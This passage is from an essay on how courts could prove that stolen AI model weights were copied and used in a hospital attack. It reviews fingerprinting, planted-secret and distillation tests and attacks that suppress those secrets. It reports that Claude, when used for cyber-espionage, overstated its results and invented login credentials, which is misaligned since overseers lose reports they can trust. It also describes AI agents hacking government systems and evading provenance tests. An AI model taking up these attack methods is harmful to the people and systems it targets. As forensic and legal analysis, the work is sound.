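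There is no proof that this test gives exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. On every related pair they were close to zero. The test still worked when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 blocks of hidden units with a new block trained from scratch. It also worked after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept.

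The researchers also trained two models that differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of the training data. The test correctly found no strong match, but one of its four results was 0.027. An expert who treated any result below 0.05 as a match would have accused an innocent developer. Since real copies produce extremely small values, a court could require a much stricter threshold without missing many copies.

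Replacing one block at a time is a fairly mild attack. A state with thousands of chips could retrain much more of the model, and these experiments don't show how much retraining would hide the copy. But a thief that retrains more of the model saves less by stealing it.

### A fingerprint from the attention weights

The method that Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, describe doesn't depend on the order of the units at all. It uses two matrices (tables of weights) from each attention layer, the part of a model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. Engineers call them the query matrix, Q, and the key matrix, K. A thief can disguise both by multiplying Q by some matrix C and changing K to compensate, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. But the compensation cancels out when one multiplies the two together:

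(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

The fingerprint therefore comes from the products QKᵀ and QᵀK. From the first, a program takes the 256 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. From the second, it takes the 256 largest eigenvalues, a similar set of scaling factors. Neither the multiplication trick nor reordering changes these values. The program rescales each list and repeats the process for the first eight layers, which gives 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences:

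distance = Σ |target fingerprint − suspect fingerprint|

The researchers treat two models as related if the distance between them is below 24. Llama 2 7B was 0.8 from its chat version and 12.7 from Code Llama, while the closest unrelated model, Mistral 7B, was 34.5 away. A version of Llama 2 that other researchers had pruned to 1.3 billion weights, without retraining, was 23.3 away, just under the threshold. When the researchers reordered the weights of another model, OPT-1.3B, the result was 0.005 from the original.

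Zhang and colleagues reported 99.6 percent accuracy on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. They chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on that benchmark, so the figure probably overstates the method's accuracy a little, although accuracy stayed above 99 percent for thresholds from 22 to 26. The main failure was on a model that contained only a small share of another's weights. A distance is also harder to interpret than a p-value, because nobody knows how often unrelated models in general would fall below 24. It rarely happened among the models the researchers tested.

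They also found serious problems with two rival methods, REEF and HuRef, which run text through both models and compare what happens inside. REEF's similarity score for Llama 2 and the unrelated Mistral 7B rose from 0.20 to 0.68 when the researchers used a different set of texts. With HuRef, they raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent by searching for an input that would make them look alike. If an expert uses such a method, the other side should ask who chose the texts.

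*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer fingerprint, which measures how quickly the largest eigenvalues decrease in each weight matrix. Reordering the units doesn't affect this measure, and training after the initial, most expensive stage seems to change it little. It is useful for sorting large collections of models, and the paper tests it on up to 499. But the paper's method of tracing a model's origin picks the most similar model from a list of candidates, so it would return a parent even for a model that had none. In court, the method could help find a suspect model but would be poor evidence that the model was derived from the stolen one.

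### Dated checkpoints

A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first. The company could reply that the developer had copied its model, or that both had started from the same published one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't tell whether one model was copied from the other or both were built from a third. Developers build on each other's models, as Mistral did when it made Miqu from Llama 2, so the expert should also compare both models with any published model that either side might have used.

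The developer can prepare for this argument during training. Most developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. If the developer computes a hash of each checkpoint and submits it to an independent timestamping service, it can later prove that the checkpoint existed by the date of the timestamp. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.

A series of checkpoints from the random starting weights to the finished model is good evidence of who trained it, because a thief who took only the final version wouldn't have the earlier ones. A hash of the finished model is much weaker evidence, since a thief could have made one too. An expert could also rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint.

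Dated checkpoints also protect the company from a false accusation. A dishonest developer could obtain the company's model, retrain it a little and present the result as the stolen original, and the tests would show a genuine match. Requiring the developer to produce a file whose hash it had lodged before the company's model existed would prevent this.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen for others to use, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had described its own work honestly, not about stolen weights. The case still shows how a striking match between two models can fail to settle whether one was derived from the other.

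In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated a simple statistic for each layer of a model: the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the weights in each of four attention matrices. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. They then measured the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 is a perfect match.

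The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper argues that Huawei converted Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model, which divides parts of each layer into several "experts" and uses only some of them at a time, and then trained it further. The paper also shows that known derivatives, including one mixture-of-experts model made from an earlier Qwen, kept curves similar to their parents'.

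Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying it had not built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model and had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics objected that the method produced false positives. Some applied it to other models and reported correlations above 0.8 between pairs with no known connection.

The critics' objection is reasonable, because any two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will be highly correlated, whatever their origin. Engineers who use similar training recipes may well get similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, so 0.927 was only slightly above the range they had already seen. Twelve models are too few to show how unlikely it is that such similar patterns would arise independently, though Yoon and colleagues called it extremely unlikely.

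The accusation against Huawei may still be right, and a correlation of 0.927 would be a good reason to investigate. But the method reduces millions of weights to a single number before comparing them, which throws away most of the evidence. The test that matches individual hidden units avoids this weakness, because similar training recipes don't put the same units in the same places. Since Huawei had published Pangu's weights, either side could have tried a stronger test. In a lawsuit, the judge could also have ordered Huawei to produce its checkpoints and training logs.

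### What a match leaves open

If the expert gets the company's weights and finds an overwhelming match, this proves that the company's model descends from the developer's, but not who took the weights or when. The company might have bought them from an intelligence service or a criminal, or downloaded them after a leak. Miqu's weights showed that it came from Llama 2, but contained no clue to who had leaked it. The match also doesn't prove that the company knew about the theft, or that its model attacked the hospital.

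The company's most plausible innocent explanation for a similar model would be distillation. Someone who sees only a distilled model's answers could easily mistake it for a copy. White-box tests can distinguish the two, because they classify a distilled model as unrelated if it started from its own random weights. Distillation alone therefore can't explain a match on these tests.

Companies often distil into an existing model, though, and the tests will then match the distilled model to that existing one. DeepSeek trained several small versions of Qwen and Llama on the answers of its own R1. Zhang and colleagues measured three of them and found each within 5 of the Qwen or Llama model it started from. Their fingerprint traced the source of the weights, so a lawyer would need other evidence to show which model's answers were used in training.

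Comparing answers can also make a derived model look unrelated to its parent. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the next word, Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models did. The white-box tests easily identified Code Llama as derived from Llama 2.

If the tests find no match, the company may have distilled its model from the developer's, trained it independently, or disguised a copy very well. In the invented case, distillation would still need explaining, because the developer never let outsiders use its model.

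## Identifying a copied model from its answers alone

Even if the company selling access to the suspect model never hands over its weights, the developer can open an account, send the model questions and study the answers. Even a moderately strong result would help the developer persuade an American court to order the company to produce the weights. If no court has power over the company, the answers may be the only evidence of where its model came from.

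An investigator can search the suspect model's answers for traces of the original model's training, unusual mistakes that the two models share, or secret responses that the developer planted before the theft.

### Traces of the training order

Developers normally shuffle their training texts into a random order, and the finished model has memorized the later texts slightly better than the earlier ones. A copy inherits this pattern, but a model trained independently, even on exactly the same texts, doesn't have it because the texts were in a different order.

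Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built a test on this. The investigator takes a random sample of excerpts from the developer's training texts and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. The investigator then ranks the excerpts twice, by probability and by position in the training order, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

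ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of excerpts and d is the difference between an excerpt's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose there are five excerpts, and the suspect model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Although 0.8 is a high correlation, 8 of the 120 possible orders would match at least this well, so the p-value is 0.067.

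Real correlations are much weaker, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many excerpts. A correlation of 0.01 would give a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 excerpts, which is weak evidence, and about 10⁻²³ with a million. The p-value is valid as long as the developer actually shuffled the texts, regardless of what they were or how the company trained its model.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, which hides the pattern. The investigator can correct for this by dividing the suspect model's probability for each excerpt by the probability from an unrelated reference model. The result depends heavily on the reference. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested one Pythia model against its own training order with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 with no reference, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a sibling model trained on nearly the same texts in another order.

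They also tested just over 40 models made by further training Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In the three clearest failures, the further training had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The test also exposed a labelling error, because one widely used Pythia model matched the training order of a different dataset from the one named in its documentation.

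An opposing lawyer would notice that the paper gives the size of the Pythia samples as 100,000 tokens in one place and as 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens in another. The discrepancy makes it unclear how much the test needs to query a model, but it doesn't affect whether the test's p-values are valid.

Many services don't reveal probabilities, so the investigator can instead send the first 16 tokens of each excerpt and check whether the model's next token matches the excerpt's. With three million excerpts and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an unmodified OLMo model.

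The researchers estimated that a test would cost about $180 at the prices OpenAI charged for one of its smaller models in May 2025. But that estimate assumes 56 million separate one-token requests, about three times as many exchanges as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. A company that monitors its traffic might well mistake the investigator for someone distilling its model and close the account.

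### When there is only text

Sometimes the investigator can't query the model and has only text it generated. One method counts the short phrases the text shares with each batch of the training data, and checks whether the text shares more with the later batches. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with 1.28 million, which is roughly ten novels.

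Another method needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times from a saved checkpoint, with the texts in a new order each time. If the suspect text came from the original model, the original should assign it a higher probability than the retrained versions do.

With tiny experimental models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06. The researchers had only two reshuffled versions to compare, which made the results less stable. These p-values are approximate. In the tiny models, the method stopped working well once the copy had further training, using 1 percent as much data as the original's training.

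### Comparing the suspect with other models

Asking two models the same questions and measuring how often they agree can wrongly suggest that one was copied from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that two Pythia models trained separately on similar texts had a similarity score of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model derived from it. A published similarity test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separately trained models, so it would have wrongly linked them.

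*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare the suspect model with a pool of candidates. The investigator sends every model the same prompts and measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the investigator adds it to a list of possible ancestors, removes it from the pool and tests the rest again. The procedure stops when no remaining candidate passes this test.

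The researchers prove that, with enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95 percent of the time, or at another rate the investigator chooses. This limits the risk of leaving out an ancestor, but doesn't equally limit the risk of naming a model that isn't one. The researchers also define the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's, but the parties in a lawsuit would be arguing about whether close answers mean descent.

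The method did well on 455 public models, all fairly small, using 100,000 prompts and one token of each answer. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list it returned contained both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 models on average.

If the true source isn't in the pool, the list should be empty, and in the experiments it usually was. But the researchers filled those pools with unrelated models chosen at random. In a real dispute, the pool might contain a model closely related to the missing source. Suppose the company built its model from an unpublished version of Alibaba's Qwen, and the pool contains a published Qwen, the developer's model and 20 others. The published Qwen would probably be listed even though the company never used it. The developer's model might be too, if its training data resembled Qwen's. The investigator should include every published model the company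 could have used, and the court should let the company add more.

### Shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares one suspect model with one source model, on the principle that shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two students may both give the right answer in an exam because they know it, but the same strange wrong answers suggest copying. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use inherited variations to work out which copy came from which.

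The investigator gives the developer's model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test and keeps 40 that it consistently and confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the proportion of the 160 answers that match the developer's model. The investigator needs only ordinary text answers, and the questioning took 38 seconds in the researchers' setup.

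In one example, a model derived from the source chose the same option as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs when the threshold was set so that it wrongly matched 1 percent of the unrelated pairs.

The researchers also found that ordinary chat services can make rival tests unreliable. A test's AUC is the chance that it scores a related pair of models higher than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One rival's AUC was 0.988 when every model received the bare prompts, but 0.556 when the researchers prompted each model in its recommended way, which for most models meant wrapping the prompt in the usual chat instructions. Stemma's AUC was about 0.97 either way.

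Stemma has no mathematical guarantee against false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the sole basis for attributing a model, and I expect a judge to take that warning seriously.

### Secret questions planted in advance

A developer can prepare for a theft by training its model to give a particular response to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. If the suspect model gives the same response, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

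*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several such schemes. Instructional Fingerprinting plants eight pairs of questions and responses, and counts a single correct response as a match. Chain & Hash plants ten pairs and requires two correct responses. It uses a hash to assign each question one of 256 possible responses, so it is harder for a developer to choose pairs afterwards to fit the suspect model. An unrelated model picking at random from the 256 would get two or more right about once in 1,500 tests, but in practice it would hardly ever produce any of the 256.

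Sun and colleagues' own scheme, PROSE, plants a habit instead of fixed responses. The developer trains the model to end its answers on one subject, such as school mathematics, with sentences that follow certain secret patterns of meaning. The words and numbers can vary. The investigator asks 100 ordinary mathematics questions and counts the answers that follow a pattern. The threshold for a match comes from this formula:

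threshold = Mp₀ + √((M/2) × ln(1/α))

M is the number of questions, p₀ is the highest plausible rate at which unmarked models follow a pattern by chance, and α is the acceptable risk of a false match. With 100 questions, a chance rate of 2.95 percent and an acceptable risk of one in a thousand, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.6 = 21.55, which rounds up to 22.

Marked models followed a pattern in 96 to 100 of their answers under normal conditions. PROSE identified three marked models under all 19 conditions the researchers tried, including compression and rewording, and didn't match any of the three unmarked versions, but this is a small sample. The one-in-a-thousand figure also assumes that unrelated models behave like those the researchers used to estimate the chance rate. If a company happened to teach its model a similar way of finishing calculations, the real risk of a false match would be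 higher.

A court will want proof that the secrets existed before the dispute. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could question the suspect model, pick out odd answers, train its own model to repeat them and call them planted. To rule this out, the developer should put the questions, expected responses, scoring rule and threshold in one file, along with a hash of the exact model that contains the secrets. It should then lodge a hash of the file, as it would for a checkpoint, and reveal the file in court.

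The developer should also divide the secrets into batches, because every question it sends to the suspect service reveals something to the service's operator. It could use one batch to investigate and save another for a demonstration that both sides' experts attend.

A developer that planted nothing in its model can still write secret questions after a theft, as long as it has kept a copy of the version that was stolen. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds text to multiple-choice questions to push the developer's unmodified model towards an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same switch. With 20 questions for each of four source models, the average AUC was 0.986. Three of the four scored a perfect 1, so the fourth must have scored about 0.94.

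The added text sometimes pushed unrelated models towards the same answers. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the threshold beforehand, using models known to be unrelated if possible. The developer should seal these questions too before sending any to the suspect. Otherwise, it could write hundreds and show the court only the 20 that worked.

### A thief who knows about the tests

Most of this research assumes a thief who makes no effort to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues say they did not consider a thief who adapts to Stemma, and point out that someone who knew Stemma used a public set of questions could change how the model answers them. Sun and colleagues let their attackers compress the model or translate its answers into another language and back, but assume that they don't know the secret patterns. Wu and colleagues assume that the company hasn't seen the questions and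 will answer them like any other customer's. Qiu and colleagues built their collection from models whose makers had publicly named the model they started from, so none of those makers was trying to hide its origin.

An intelligence service would have strong reason to adapt, because exposure could harm it more than it would harm a small company that had broken a licence. It can read the same papers and try the published tests on its copy before letting anyone sell access to it. If its hackers were inside the developer's network long enough to copy the weights, they may also have copied the file of secret questions.

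Planted secrets can disappear even without a deliberate attack. Sun and colleagues further trained marked models on four ordinary datasets, and only one of the five older schemes survived all four. Deliberate attacks are even more effective. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) suppressed most of the secret responses, and often all of them, in three planted schemes (*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*). They did this without knowing the secrets or noticeably reducing the quality of the service.

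A model can also pass as one it didn't come from. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that weaker models can be made to pass consistently as stronger ones in tests meant to show customers which model they are getting. A company could do this to overcharge its customers without having stolen the stronger model's weights. A company that did steal the weights could therefore claim that it had only imitated the developer's model to attract business. A secret response planted in the developer's model is much harder to imitate without knowing the secret, so a well-kept secret is better evidence against this defence than general similarity between the two models' answers.

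### False accusations and missed copies

A test can wrongly match an unrelated model or miss a real copy. Courts need both error rates because each error harms a different party, and a low rate for one doesn't imply a low rate for the other.

Suppose a developer runs Stemma on 200 services, only one of which uses its stolen model. At the published rates, the developer has an 88 percent chance of detecting the copy but should also expect about two false matches, so any given match has less than a one in three chance of being the copy. A match would be far more persuasive if the developer had tested only one company, which it already suspected for other reasons.

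The 1 percent rate is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from 672 unrelated pairs, so it represents only six or seven false matches. The pairs also reuse the same 14 source models. For a frontier model unlike any of these, the rate could be several times higher or lower.

The training-order test protects better against false accusations because its p-value doesn't depend on finding a representative set of unrelated models. Low p-values can still occur by chance. One of the many comparisons between unrelated models gave 0.014, so a court should require a much smaller value, as it should for comparisons of weights. Running two tests that depend on different features, such as training order and planted secrets, would also help, since an innocent company is unlikely to fail both.

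A failure to match is weak evidence of innocence, because the investigator may have asked too few questions or the thief may have removed the evidence. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless propose using their p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", and write that a higher score makes copying less likely. In their experiments the score averaged above 0.85 for innocent models and near zero for derived ones, so it is of some use. But a p-value of 0.85 is not an 85 percent chance of innocence, and a thief who had disguised the copy could also get a high score. A company that wants to clear itself should offer its weights or training records to an independent expert.

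### Stolen weights or distillation

If the developer sells access to its model, a suspect company can admit distillation and deny theft. The tests differ in how well they can tell the two apart:

| Test | Evidence on distillation | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training order | Not tested | Probably copied weights |
| Pool of candidates | Not tested on students of the source model | Copied weights or distillation |
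| Stemma | Not tested on students of the source model | Copied weights, perhaps distillation |
| Older planted secrets | Did not pass to distilled models | Copied weights |
| PROSE | Passed to distilled models | Copied weights or distillation |

Stemma's collection includes "student" models, which were trained on the answers of a "teacher" model, but the researchers grouped each student with the model that supplied its starting weights. For example, they counted a version of Mistral trained on a DeepSeek model's answers as a relative of Mistral. Their results therefore don't measure how often Stemma would match a student to its teacher.

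The training-order test probably distinguishes a stolen copy from a student distilled from the model's answers, because a student doesn't see the teacher's training texts in their original order. I'm less sure about very heavy distillation. Text-only methods work because a model's answers contain faint traces of its training order, and a student trained on billions of tokens of those answers might absorb some of those traces. Someone should check whether this happens before an expert relies on the method in court.

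The evidence is clearest for secrets planted in the original model. Sun and colleagues trained other models, called students, on 1,000 answers from a model marked this way. None of the five older marking schemes carried over to a student, presumably because people collecting ordinary answers don't ask the secret questions. A newer scheme, PROSE, did carry over, even when only 5 percent of the answers were about mathematics. The student trained on that mix followed the secret patterns in 57 of 100 answers, well above the threshold of 22.

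PROSE survives distillation, which is useful to a developer that wants to catch every kind of copying but a drawback for one that has to prove theft of the weights. The developer could plant both PROSE's patterns and fixed secret responses. If the suspect model gave the secret responses as well as following the patterns, distillation would be a poor explanation. If it only followed the patterns, the company might have distilled the developer's model, or it might have stolen the weights and lost or suppressed the secret responses.

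In the invented case, the company couldn't have distilled the model through an ordinary account. But a state might have stolen the weights, run the model on its own machines and trained a new one on the answers. Comparing the two models' weights wouldn't reveal this, but a mark like PROSE might.

### Records to keep before a theft

Some of this evidence is impossible to recreate later, so a developer should decide what to keep while it is still training the model:

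- **The training texts and their exact order.** The developer should lodge a hash of the order before it releases or loses the model. Without that, it could invent an order by sorting texts according to how probable the suspect model finds them, and the test would show a striking match.
- **A reference model.** A small model trained on the same texts in a different order would make the training-order test far more sensitive. In the Pythia experiments, even a reference with about a fifth as many weights as the suspect reduced the p-value from 0.21 to 8 × 10⁻¹².
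- **Late checkpoints.** The developer needs these, and the software and settings to resume training, if it wants to test short pieces of text.
- **The sealed secrets.** It should also record who has had access to them, because a leak would let a thief remove the marks or someone else plant them in an innocent model.
- **Results on unrelated models.** The developer should keep all of them, including false matches, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing a convenient threshold.
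- **Logs of who questioned the model.** These would show whether a company could have collected enough answers for distillation.

Keeping the training texts carries a legal risk. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may not want to disclose them for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. They suggest letting an outside expert run the test on a part the developer is willing to show, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. The developer should lodge a separate hash for that part in advance, so that it can prove that order without showing the other side the rest of its training data.

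## Connecting a particular harm to the stolen model

Suppose everyone accepts that the foreign company is selling access to a copy of the stolen model. The patient still has to prove that this copy attacked the hospital, and that the injury would not have happened without it. Comparing weights or questioning a live model does not settle either point. The hospital has only some commands and text the agent left behind.

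### When the developer keeps the logs

A model's use in an attack is easiest to prove when the attacker rents the model from its developer. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions.

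Anthropic could see the accounts, the instructions and the pace of the work. At the peak, Claude made several requests a second, which no human operator could do, and the company estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said the users mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

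In a lawsuit, records like these could establish which model the attacker used. If the same command appears in the developer's log at 14:03:07 and in the victim's server log a second later, the attacker almost certainly used that developer's model. The victim's log also helps show whether the attack succeeded. Claude's own report of breaking into a hospital doesn't prove that it did, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work.

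Anthropic published much less information than it had. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that its report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as server addresses that let others recognise the same attack. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately.

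The criticism is fair, but it matters less to a litigant than to security teams, because an American court can order an American company to produce its logs. Anthropic's logs cover only Claude, though, so if the group used another developer's model for part of the work, Anthropic would have no record of it to produce.

### When the attacker runs the model

Identifying the model behind an attack is much harder without a developer's logs, as an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of the attackers' own files, 1,395 of them according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026). Few victims will have evidence this good, but Dream still could not determine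 which model the agents ran on, according to Lee's *Dark models* (2026).

The files did identify two agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. A framework, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and passes instructions back and forth. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the hackers as using open-source models, but the evidence seems to show only that the frameworks were open source. An attacker can connect the same framework to a downloaded, rented or stolen model.

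Investigators can sometimes identify the model an attacker used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes another campaign, in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed. But a configuration file can misidentify a model, because someone running a stolen model on a private server can give it any name.

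The best evidence would be a seized machine that holds both the weights and the records of the attack. An expert could then compare the weights with the developer's sealed copy and match the session records to the hospital's logs. A witness who worked for the attackers might also connect the model to the attack. If the attackers used the model through a company that sells access to it, that company may have logs as good as Anthropic's, but it has a strong incentive not to keep them. Lee notes that the makers of Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products, so a victim shouldn't expect voluntary disclosure.

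### Recognising a model by its writing

Without a machine or a witness, the patient's expert has to work from the agent's output. Models have habits of wording and punctuation. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models could name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers, without a list of candidates. The most successful, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 60 percent of the texts and the exact model for 11 percent.

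It was almost never wrong about the developer when the text came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but it was right for only 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers. It also did poorly on recent models, identifying the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An unreleased model would be even harder to identify, because nobody outside the company has seen its writing.

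The developer is in a better position because it can run its sealed copy, generate thousands of samples and train a classifier to tell them from other models' output. Several teams have tested such classifiers on public models. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used text about financial risk, *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used answers to open-ended questions, and *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) used C programs.

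| Material | Candidates | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text, unaltered (Armstrong) | 7 | 98.7% | 14% |
| Same text, paraphrased | 7 | 53.1% | 14% |
| Same text, rewritten in another style | 7 | 29.0% | 14% |
| General answers, unaltered (Modarres and colleagues) | 8 | 81% | 12.5% |
| Same answers, paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation | 8 | 56% | 12.5% |
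| Answers from two related Llama models | 2 | 61–72% | 50% |
| C programs (Bisztray and colleagues) | 5 | 95.4% | 20% |

The results for code look the most promising, since an attacker can't reword a program as freely as a ransom note without breaking it. But the programs tested were answers to set exercises, such as sorting a list of numbers, and came from models of 2025 or earlier. The methods may not be as accurate on a few lines of commands from a hospital server.

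Rewriting causes the most trouble when the classifier doesn't detect it. Armstrong also tested a version that could give no answer when its confidence was low. When texts had been rewritten in another style, this version still named a single wrong model for 41 percent of them on average, and for 86 percent of the texts from one model. Training the classifier on examples of the same kinds of rewriting brought accuracy back above 99 percent, but an expert won't usually know how the attacker changed the text.

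Some of these mistakes would point to an innocent developer. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested a classifier on newer versions of the models it had learned to recognise, and the classifier attributed about a third of Gemini's texts to Claude. The share rose to just over half when the kind of text was also new. Distillation causes a similar problem. The three best detectors that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. The stolen model in the invented case was never public, but it probably writes much like the developer's public models, which anyone can distil.

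An expert should include every plausible alternative among the models the classifier chooses between, particularly models distilled from the developer's own, and report how often the classifier confuses them. Several separate texts from the same attack would be better evidence than one. If the developer saved its model's late checkpoints, it could also test the texts for traces of the order in which the model saw its training data.

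### Traps set before the attack

A hospital can collect better evidence if it prepares for an attack. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that look valuable to an intruder, such as a server that hands out passwords. To get the passwords, an attacking AI agent has to name its model as part of the connection procedure and write a short explanation of the change it wants to make. A program accepts the name if it is plausible, and otherwise compares the explanation with writing samples from known models.

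The method identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90 to 92 percent of the time on two traps. Other tests in the fake service identified the agent's framework out of four in 92 percent of runs, based on how it handled delays and hid passwords. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped identify them.

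They also describe an earlier system, Trace, which identifies the model family behind an agent from the commands the agent runs on a decoy server. The hospital has similar evidence. Trace identified the right family in 98 percent of sessions, but there were only seven families to choose from, each represented by one model, and all the models attempted the same hacking exercise.

The developer could include the stolen model among the candidates by running its own sealed copy against the same trap. If the thief had retrained the stolen copy, its behaviour might have changed. The method also doesn't help a hospital that had no trap in place when it was attacked.

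### Watermarks

Some developers mark their models' output deliberately. In a common scheme called KGW, the program uses each token to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and then slightly favours the green ones. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that knows how to make the lists can count the green tokens:

z = (green tokens − expected green tokens) ÷ standard deviation

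Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance and the detector requires a z-score of at least 4. In a text of 50 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 25 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5, so the detector requires at least 40 green tokens, or 80% of the text. In a text of 200 tokens it requires 129, or about 65%, so a short watermarked text is easier to miss than a long one.

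In a test published in July 2026, Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tried KGW and two other schemes:

| Scheme | Unaltered marked texts missed | Detected marks lost after paraphrase | Unmarked human texts flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

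These stark figures come from a small experiment. It used 30 texts per scheme, each only 50 tokens long, from models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. It tested an open-source version of SynthID, not the system Google runs. The paraphrase results come from many paraphrases of even fewer texts, because the detector had found the watermark in only nine KGW texts, five Unigram texts and six SynthID texts to begin with.

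In a larger study that Tamim and Khan cite, SynthID caught 99.8 percent of unaltered texts. Moderate paraphrasing lowered that to about 50 percent, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT cut detection below 30 percent for every scheme in the study. So the high miss rates on unaltered text probably reflect the experiment's small size, but the weakness against paraphrasing seems real.

These watermarking schemes have a more basic weakness when weights are stolen, because they normally work in the software that picks each token from the model's output probabilities, not in the weights. If a thief runs the weights with ordinary software, the text will have no watermark, however good the scheme is.

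### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The patient must prove both that the attacker used the stolen model and that the harm would not have happened without the theft, which lawyers call but-for causation. If the attacker could have broken in just as easily with a model that anyone can download, the theft made no difference to the patient.

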